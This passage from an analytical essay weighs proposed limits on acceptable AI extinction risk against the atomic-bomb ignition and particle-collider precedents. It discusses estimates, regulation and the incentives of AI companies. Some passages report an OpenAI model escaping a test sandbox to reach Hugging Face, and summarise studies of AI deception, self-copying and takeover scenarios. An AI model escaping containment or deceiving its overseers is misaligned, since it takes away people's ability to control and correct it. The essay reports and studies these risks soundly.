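| 1 percent | 90 percent | 69 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99999 percent | 69 million years |

The half-life grows in proportion to the time between attempts, so halving the frequency of attempts doubles the half-life. Engels and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider how often people take the risk as well as how large it is.

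The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of failing, whatever happened before. This may be wrong if *p* reflects doubt about whether a method works at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a method of control always fails and a 90 percent chance that it always works. The first attempt has a 10 percent chance of failing, but if it succeeds, later attempts will too. The chance of still being in control after ten attempts is then 90 percent, instead of the 35 percent the formula gives. The real figure is probably between the two, since a method that works on one system may fail on a more capable one.

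### Russell's limit

Russell is one of the few people to have proposed a limit on the risk from AI. In testimony on December 2, 2025, for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the risk the human race would accept as reasonable was "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He saw nothing in what chief executives and other experts were saying to suggest that the risk from AI was anywhere near that low.

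On April 30, 2026, the judge in the OpenAI trial told the lawyers that Russell, an expert witness, could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe" scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). As in the collider lawsuits, the court avoided the question of how much risk is acceptable, though this dispute was about a company's promises to a founder.

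One of Russell's two grounds for his limit was a comparison with natural dangers. In his testimony, he said that the risk from AI should be "comparable or better than the background risk that we face from asteroids". People at CERN and Brookhaven had considered the same asteroid test for RHIC, and Kent's objections to it apply here too.

Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is also a lenient way to apply the test, because it is the top of Kent's range for the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids. If the actual risk is at the bottom of that range, one in a billion, the limit would allow AI to be ten times as dangerous as asteroids.

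His other argument is based on nuclear safety. He told Whitworth that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be" between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He made the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter because he reasoned that extinction is worse than a meltdown.

The nuclear risk used as a starting point varies widely. At a conference in Munich, Russell used one in a million for a meltdown and kept one in 100 million for extinction, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*. Engels and colleagues give the American limit for damage to a reactor's core as one in 10,000 per year, which is a thousand times higher than the figure Russell gave Whitworth. A limit 10 to 100 times stricter would allow a yearly extinction risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The figures may refer to accidents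 of different severity, since damage to a core does not always release much radiation.

The size of the step from meltdown to extinction is harder to defend. Suppose that a meltdown kills 1,000 people. Extinction would kill eight million times as many, so on Kent's principle the limit should be at least eight million times stricter:

10⁻⁷ ÷ (8 × 10⁶) ≈ 10⁻¹⁴ per year.

Russell's limit is about a million times looser than this. In a world of eight billion people, it allows 80 expected deaths a year. RHIC would have met it even at the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, and Calogero's limit for physics experiments was 10,000 times stricter than Russell's. It is therefore hard to argue that Russell faults AI for missing an impossibly strict standard.

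Engels and colleagues also cite an American limit for aircraft of one fatality per 100,000 hours, which shows how borrowing a limit from another field can go wrong. If an AI system ran for all 8,760 hours of a year and had a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in each hour, the yearly risk would be about 8 percent. The limit is tolerable for aircraft because an accident kills only the people on board and perhaps some on the ground.

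### Zero risk and red lines

Russell has not always used the same limit. He told Handelsblatt that rules are effective only if following them reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which for human extinction would presumably be "zero". He told Whitworth that building AI more powerful than humans was like putting the whole world on a plane that would never land, and that people should not board unless they were "absolutely sure" that everyone had done their job.

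A limit of zero is easy to agree with, but no one can show that they have met it. It is very hard to show even that the risk is below Russell's limit of one in 100 million because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, a safety argument may itself be wrong. If a flawed argument would leave a one in ten chance of extinction in a given year, the chance of a flaw must be below one in ten million to meet Russell's limit.

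Russell argued in Munich that before a company releases a product, it should have to demonstrate that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. He says no one can yet reliably estimate that risk, so the rule would stop the release of the most capable systems until researchers understand them much better. He seems to intend this, since he told Handelsblatt that AGI should come only when the scientific community is convinced that it is safe and the public broadly accepts it.

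He also acknowledged that "safe" is difficult to define for AI. A plane should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to, but a general AI system has countless uses and can do harm in countless ways. He therefore proposed "behavioral red lines", things an AI system must never do, such as copying itself without human permission, pretending to be a person, or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

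Red lines are easier to write into law than a probability of extinction, and an inspector can recognize a violation. But someone still has to decide how low the rate of violations must be, because tests cannot show that it is zero. If a test finds no violations in 1,000 attempts, the rule of three implies only that the rate in similar attempts is probably below 0.3 percent.

### A million times the limit

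Comparing Hubinger's estimate with Russell's limit requires converting it to a yearly risk. If the risk is the same every year and adds up to 10 percent over a decade, the yearly risk is

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 percent.

This is about a million times the limit of one in 100 million. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent over 30 years equals 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year, or roughly 350,000 to 740,000 times the limit.

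Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", but in Munich he put the factor at ten million. The larger figure comes from dividing a 10 percent chance of extinction over an unstated period by an acceptable risk of one in 100 million per year. It would be right only if the chance of extinction were 10 percent every year.

The yearly average also does not show when the danger would come. Hubinger considers present models a low risk and worries about superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives halfway through the decade, nearly all of his 10 percent falls in the last five years, at about 2 percent a year. A yearly limit would then allow AI development for a while and forbid it later.

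Compton's reported limit was for a single project, so it can be compared with a total risk without any conversion. Ten percent is about 33,000 times three in a million. Among eight billion people, the expected deaths at each level are:

| Risk | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's estimate, over a decade | over 10⁻¹ | over 800 million |
| Compton's reported limit, for the whole project | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 24,000 |
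| Russell's limit, over a decade | 10⁻⁷ | 800 |

Even many sceptics would have trouble justifying an estimate within Russell's limit. Someone who thinks that AI has only a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction in the next decade puts the yearly risk at about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times the limit. To meet it, a sceptic has to believe that the risk for the decade is below one in ten million. LeCun may believe this, since "negligibly small" is vague enough to include a risk that low, but finding the usual scenarios far-fetched does not justify so much confidence.

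### Rules without a probability

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Russell accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty" for letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026). With one bullet in six chambers, Russian roulette carries a 17 percent risk of death, which is within Hinton's range. In an interview with NDTV, Russell asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

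The best-known AI rules set no numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The Act quantifies the harm but not how likely it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, tells companies to define their own risk levels by what a model can do and lets them add probability estimates.

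OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their safeguards to capability thresholds, none of which is a maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts dangerous capabilities into levels called "High" and "Critical", each of which requires safeguards.

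Capability thresholds are more practical than limits on the probability of catastrophe because testers can check whether a model can break into a secure computer network, but have no comparable way to measure the chance that it will end civilization. Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgment about probability, since whoever sets it must think that models below it are safe enough. Unless they state the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, outsiders cannot tell how safe that is.

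The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump announced with technology executives on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Steinbock's *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), it commits companies to internal controls, outside auditors and supervision by their boards. Steinbock, a critic of the accord, says it has no effective means of enforcement. The companies also pledged to cooperate regularly on evolving safety standards, which could still lead to a numerical limit on risk. But standards for internal controls usually specify what a company must do, not how much risk may remain afterward.

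Two days after Hubinger's statement, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, and for criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. To get certified, a company would have to show that it can contain the model, for example with a kill switch. Khanna did not say how reliable the containment must be, a figure that a nuclear regulator would ask for. (He attributed the 10 percent figure to Coxon, the researcher who resigned, but Hubinger gave it.)

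He also proposed mandatory insurance for AI systems that act on their own on open networks. Insurers would then have to price some AI risks, and those prices would imply probabilities. This could work for accidents that cost millions or billions of dollars, but it would reveal little about the probability of extinction, because no insurers or claimants would survive.

Russell's statement that the human race would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year is a claim about public opinion, but he supported it with comparisons to other dangers. Axios similarly writes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That is very likely true, but it leaves a wide range between 10 percent and Russell's limit. Learning what limit most people would set within that range would require surveys that specify the outcome and the period, and describe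 the benefits as well as the danger.

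## Where AI resembles the bomb and collider cases and where it differs

| Question | Bomb test | RHIC | LHC | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an agreed mechanism? | Yes, nitrogen fusing in the air | Yes, a negative strangelet absorbing nuclei | Yes, a stable black hole growing inside the Earth | No, several competing scenarios |
| Is there a tested theory? | Largely, though nobody had measured nitrogen fusion | Partly; theory could not settle whether strange matter is stable | Partly; nobody has observed Hawking radiation or extra dimensions | No |
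| Has nature run the experiment? | Partly, in stars | Yes, with cosmic rays, though under different conditions | Yes, with cosmic rays striking white dwarfs | No |
| What kind of figure is there? | None in LA-602; Buck reported an estimate | Upper bounds | None | Personal estimates, often 10 percent or more |
| Who reviewed the risk? | The project's own physicists, in secret | Four physicists whom the director picked, and three at CERN | CERN physicists, then an outside panel | Mainly the companies, with some outside testers |
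| What would waiting have cost? | Perhaps a longer war | Later discoveries | Later discoveries | Later benefits, and perhaps a rival's lead |
| Is it one decision or many? | One test, then larger bombs | One machine, running for 25 years | One machine | Many, by competing companies and countries |

Some of the people who warn that AI could cause extinction work or have worked for the companies that build the most advanced systems. Harlan Stewart, in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, calls this an unusual situation with which humanity has little experience. Teller was also an insider when he raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but Bethe's calculation soon persuaded him the fear was groundless, and nobody has produced a comparable calculation for AI.

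### Whose science covers the danger

Teller feared a nuclear reaction, and the physicists building the bomb were the people best qualified to analyze it. AI developers are less able to analyze the risk they are creating. Benthall points to a popular scenario in which somebody uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. Whether that could happen depends on facts about viruses, which AI researchers have not established. If such a virus is possible, he argues, people might eventually invent it without AI. He would therefore put more effort into public health and rules that deter anyone from creating such viruses, whatever tools they use.

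AI researchers have no special authority on epidemics, but the date still matters because vaccines and treaties take years to prepare. The number of people who could make the virus matters too. Calogero gave a similar warning about genetic engineering.

In other scenarios, AI itself takes over. Hinton told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall replies that AI takeover is a question for social scientists. They would need to study how easily people could sabotage the AI's supply of energy and components, and who would pay to keep it running.

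Killing everyone is also difficult. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) gives the example of a plague that kills 99.99 percent of eight billion people, which would still leave 800,000 survivors. If the atmosphere had ignited, the fire would have spread without anyone's help, whereas an AI system would probably have to complete a long series of steps that people could interrupt. This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than loss of control. It is less reassuring if the system can plan, because, unlike burning nitrogen, it might respond to countermeasures.

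### Evidence from weaker systems

Physicists could use cosmic-ray collisions as evidence about the safety of colliders. Advanced AI has no natural equivalent, but companies do have records of their own systems. The computer scientist Cal Newport writes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and found no serious incident. (An agent here is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer.) If the scan covered 30 million records, the rule of three puts the chance of a serious incident below one in ten million per record, assuming the scan would have caught one.

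That bound applies only to agents like the ones on record. Newport worries about a different kind, which runs for days without supervision, has hacking tools and lacks the usual safeguards. In 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test environment and gained access to the data platform Hugging Face. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's explanation that the safeguards were off and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

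Mitchell's explanation puts the blame on OpenAI, but it does not make the danger smaller. A careless technician at RHIC could not have made strange matter stable, so the risk depended on physics that nobody could change. The risk from AI depends partly on how companies behave. They can raise it by hurrying or lower it with better security, so anyone making a forecast like Hubinger's has to guess which they will do.

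*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might help an AI system escape control, such as deceiving people or copying itself. It rates each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

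The review rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence, not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support. The two studies of self-copying conflicted, and the evidence leaned against models understanding their own situation. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The review covered only models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind current models.

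Uuk and colleagues add that a realistic test of the most dangerous AI abilities might be too irresponsible to run. Johnson had noticed the same problem with the colliders, where the only direct test was the experiment the plaintiffs wanted to stop.

### Three in a million in wartime

Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million for a weapon that might decide a world war. By that standard, a 10 percent risk from a commercial product in peacetime cannot be acceptable. Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, makes the peacetime part of this argument without mentioning Compton. He imagines a new form of nuclear power that gives the world cheap energy but has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and thinks most people would hold off. Spread evenly, that risk is about 0.2 percent a year. Hubinger's estimate for AI is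 about five times higher.

Compton's figure adds little to this argument, because he may have improvised it long after the war and one physicist's limit does not bind anyone else. It is more useful as a reply to people who defend AI by saying that earlier scientists also risked global catastrophe. Even by Buck's account, Compton would have refused a risk anywhere near the one Hubinger sees in AI.

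Wiggins's reactor argument needs no precedent, but its conclusion depends on the size of the risk. A 10 percent chance of extinction amounts to 16 million expected deaths a year for 50 years. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills several million people a year by most estimates, so the reactor would be worse than what it replaced. If the chance were 0.1 percent, expected deaths would fall to 160,000 a year, and the reactor might save lives on average. Anyone who would still refuse it must think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths, as Compton did.

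Wiggins mainly wanted to explain why the estimates for AI do not frighten people more. He points to the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by the emotions it provokes. The newspaper scare over RHIC is consistent with this, since a vivid story alarmed people about a danger that was probably zero. Public alarm, or the lack of it, is therefore poor evidence of what risk people would accept if they thought about it.

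### Showing safety before going ahead

The physics cases give some support to Russell's rule that companies must demonstrate safety before a release. Bethe, the Brookhaven reviewers, and Giddings and Mangano all argued before the experiments began that the feared disaster would not happen. In a statement that Newport reprints, Hubinger concedes that Anthropic has no equivalent argument for superintelligence, writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment" for it.

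But even Jaffe and colleagues could not prove RHIC safe by observation alone, and they had a far better theory to rely on than AI researchers have. For now, Russell's rule would therefore in effect ban the most capable systems, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

Newport's proposal is narrower. He wants companies to stop developing the unsupervised, dangerously equipped agents, and he does not believe that agents built on language models could become superintelligent. An inspector would not need to calculate the probability of extinction to check whether an agent has hacking tools or a human supervisor. But Benthall asks how long an agent would have to run, and how dangerous its equipment would have to be, before the rule applied. Newport also expects the change to cost companies almost nothing. This is probably too optimistic, because customers want agents that can work alone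 for long periods. Removing the hacking tools and restoring the safeguards would cost companies much less than giving up such agents.

### Judgments instead of calculations

The supernova bound for RHIC came from about 30 steps that anyone could check, whereas Hubinger published no steps for his number, which Ball wrote seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face incident, which Ball thought was a weak answer. On this view, it makes no sense to hold AI to a limit designed for calculated risks.

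Ball is right that we aren't shown how the number was derived, but the same is true of any lower number. Applying a limit requires someone to judge whether the risk is below it, and Ball offers no estimate of his own.

Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* mainly criticizes how people talk about AI. He argues that technology companies have convinced the public that those who build AI must know best what it will do. Johnson also wanted judges to look at experts' interests. In the collider cases, experts clearly had an interest in being reassuring. These interests are harder to judge in AI. Ball suspects that alarm can serve as advertising, since a product that might end civilization must be powerful. Benthall notes that the companies were about to sell shares to the public, but Coxon gave up his job.

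Some outsiders are also worried. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the speed of AI development. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, said that mathematicians could see the cause for concern for themselves, in response to the suspicion that such warnings are company hype. Terence Tao, who published Green's post on his blog, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

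The letter is good evidence that people outside the companies take the danger seriously. But mathematicians have special knowledge only of how fast AI is improving at mathematics, not of whether it will kill people. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, described a similar limit. Shortly before the first bomb test, a man asked him to check the arithmetic on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found no mistake, but he could not judge whether the reaction rates in the formulas were right.

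### Fears that came to nothing

Teller's fear of ignition was reasonable when he raised it, but physicists ruled it out. Fears about AI may also prove unfounded. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, by the political scientist John Mueller (2026), makes a broader version of this argument, though it does not mention ignition or the colliders. After the First World War, the British prime minister and many others predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller jokes that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who now put the risk at 10 percent can claim to have been "90 percent right".

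The joke points to a real problem, which is that survival hardly tests such a forecast. Suppose that someone gives an even chance to two possibilities, that Hubinger's 10 percent is correct and that the risk is zero. After ten safe years, the probability that Hubinger was correct is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47, or 47 percent.

For the same reason, Mueller's history is weak evidence against the forecast. If humanity had faced five separate dangers in the past century, each with a 10 percent chance of destroying it, the chance of surviving all five would still have been 59 percent. If humanity had not survived, nobody would be here to count the failed predictions.

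Mueller's examples also differ from ignition of the atmosphere, which Bethe showed would not happen. Nobody showed that a nuclear war could not happen, and governments avoided one through some mixture of restraint and luck. Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If restraint prevented those disasters, their absence is a poor argument for doing nothing about AI.

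No argument has yet settled the question for AI the way Bethe's settled it for atmospheric ignition. Gowers describes the debate as a series of layers, with obvious objections at the bottom, standard replies above them, and replies to those replies above that. His main objection used to be that AI could not want to kill people unless it had wants. He now places it in the bottom layer, among objections that people should not rely on without knowing the answers. He is still far too uncertain to urge any position, and admits that he avoided the subject for years, partly because he feared having to act on his conclusions.

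### The lives that AI might save

Delaying AI might lead to deaths it could have prevented, whereas delaying a collider holds back knowledge. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball, who reports this forecast, treats it as hype and says it leaves people who actually develop drugs staring into space.

Suppose that Hassabis is right. Disease kills roughly 50 million people a year, so postponing the cures by a year would cost about that many lives. As a share of eight billion people, this is

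(50 × 10⁶) ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.006, or 0.6 percent.

If only deaths among people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.6 percentage points. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent, and thinks another year of safety research would reduce it to 9 percent, should favor the delay even if all of Hassabis's claims are right. For someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000, the delay could lower it by at most 0.01 points, which is too little to justify waiting.

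This comparison favors speed. Many people who die of disease are old, whereas extinction would also kill the young and prevent all later generations. If the cures have only a one-in-ten chance of arriving as forecast, the break-even point falls to 0.06 points. The comparison also assumes the cures require the same systems that create the danger. Newport thinks most of what people want from language models does not depend on the riskiest agents. If that is true of medicine, people could have many of the benefits without most of the risk.

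The possible benefits of AI make it harder to apply the strictest collider limits to it. Calogero's limit of one in a trillion per year was for physics experiments, where delay would probably not kill anyone. But the benefits would have to be enormous to justify a risk of several percent, and the people who expect them have no better calculations than those who expect extinction.

### The companies that would carry on

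Brookhaven could have eliminated the risk from RHIC by cancelling it, but a company that stops developing AI doesn't eliminate the risk from AI, because its competitors can continue. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals may conclude that the world is safer if it keeps developing AI too. Alex Zhao, the OpenAI researcher who compared AI with the Trinity test, thinks that American companies could agree to slow down, but sees a much greater threat in an arms race with China.

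In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport mocks this reasoning by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. He has a fair point about responsibility, since another company's dangerous truck would not excuse Ford's. But a recall would make the owners of Ford's trucks safer whatever other carmakers did, whereas every AI company exposes everyone on Earth to risk.

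How much one company's withdrawal would help depends on what the others do. Suppose that four companies each create an independent 3 percent risk of extinction. The total is

1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5 percent.

If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 8.7 percent, which means about 220 million fewer expected deaths. If a competitor hires the first company's staff and does the same work, the risk does not fall, and if that competitor is less careful, the risk rises.

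Nobody knows which of these would happen, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to assume the worst of its rivals. People can also keep acting on this reasoning after the facts behind it have changed, as when the Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered. The argument is much weaker against a rule that binds every company than against a demand that one company stop. Internationally, the rule would have to include China, which is why Zhao worries more about the rivalry with China.

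### Acting without a calculation

Before Bethe did his calculation, nobody could sensibly have put the risk of ignition as low as one in a billion. The calculation gave the physicists good reason to worry much less. AI researchers have nothing similar yet and may never have it, because the outcome depends on human decisions as well as on the technology. So they have less reason for confidence than the physicists had in 1945, even if the true danger turns out to be no greater.

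A fear needs some support before it deserves an expensive response. Otherwise, people would have to worry about every danger that no one has calculated, including pencilets. Uuk and colleagues think the evidence on loss of control is strong enough to justify steady investment in better tests, and they reject both dismissal and short-term alarm. They also warn regulators against taking resources away from risks with firmer evidence. Ball similarly worries that talk of extinction distracts people from fraud, deepfakes and the generation of child abuse images.

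A person can doubt the AI estimates strongly and still be left with a large risk. Suppose that someone gives Hubinger's 10 percent only a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right, and thinks that the risk is otherwise zero. The risk over the decade is then

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand,

which means eight million expected deaths. To reach Russell's limit, this person would have to give Hubinger's figure at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The absence of a calculation cannot justify that much confidence.

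The lack of a calculation should therefore make people more cautious than a sound argument for safety would. But it does not make the danger more likely, so it is a weaker reason to act than a calculation showing a high risk. How far caution should go also depends on what people must give up for it. In 1942, Bethe had to spend some time on calculations. For AI, a few more safety tests would take little effort, but a pause of many years might require a substantial sacrifice.

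### Writing for colleagues and writing for the public

Reviewers might not be candid even when they calculate carefully. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared LA-602 with the Brookhaven review in a blog post and argued that reviewers write differently depending on who will read their work. The discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] LA-602 vs. RHIC Review* dates the post to June 19, 2008. Yudkowsky later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence.

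Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote LA-602 in secret for other scientists. They worked through the calculation before giving a verdict, marked where they were extrapolating, and ended by admitting that some other kind of burning might be possible. The Brookhaven reviewers began with six pages of conclusions for general readers, put the physics in appendices, and placed "Disaster Scenarios" in quotation marks in their title. Yudkowsky thought that LA-602 was written out of curiosity about the answer, whereas the Brookhaven review was public relations. He did not fear the collider, but the review made him no more certain that the collider was safe.

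Yudkowsky had some evidence about the reviewers' motives. In 2002, Jaffe told Shameer Shah, an MIT student, that no scientist who understood the physics had thought RHIC a threat at all. Jaffe also said that Wilczek had joined the review "to pay the wages of his sin", because Wilczek's letter had started the strangelet scare. Yudkowsky blamed the public's attitude to risk more than he blamed the reviewers. He believed that scientists who admitted to any danger would lose their funding, and concluded that an honest assessment would have to stay secret for 50 years.

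The physicist Sam Cohen told a story that fits this picture. At a wartime talk at Los Alamos, somebody asked Teller whether a hydrogen bomb would burn up the atmosphere. Teller answered that they were safe by about a factor of ten. Asked how accurate his data were, he smiled and said that they might be off by a factor of ten. It is hard to imagine a laboratory director telling reporters that. (Cohen added that later measurements showed a far larger margin.)

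But secrecy does not explain the difference very well. LA-602 was written a year after Trinity, so its authors could admit doubts without putting that test at risk, and the military was likely to pay for their work anyway. Batzel's 1975 letter was also secret, yet it called ignition "completely impossible". Bethe wrote for the public in 1946 and still called for a detailed new study before anyone tested an improved bomb. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano published a technical paper showing that the most popular argument for the LHC's safety had a gap. These cases suggest that it matters more whether reviewers write for experts who can check the details, and whether an awkward finding would harm the reviewers' own interests.

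Secrecy would also have prevented most of the corrections. Kent found the mistakes in the Brookhaven review because the reviewers had published their numbers. Even an honest assessment, if kept secret, would prevent the public from helping to decide what risk to accept.

Yudkowsky's claim about funding has not held for AI. Hubinger said publicly that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic carried on. Reviews may still be slanted, because AI companies write about safety for customers, investors and governments as well as for other researchers. A company can now appear honest, or even promote itself, by admitting risk without giving outsiders anything to check.
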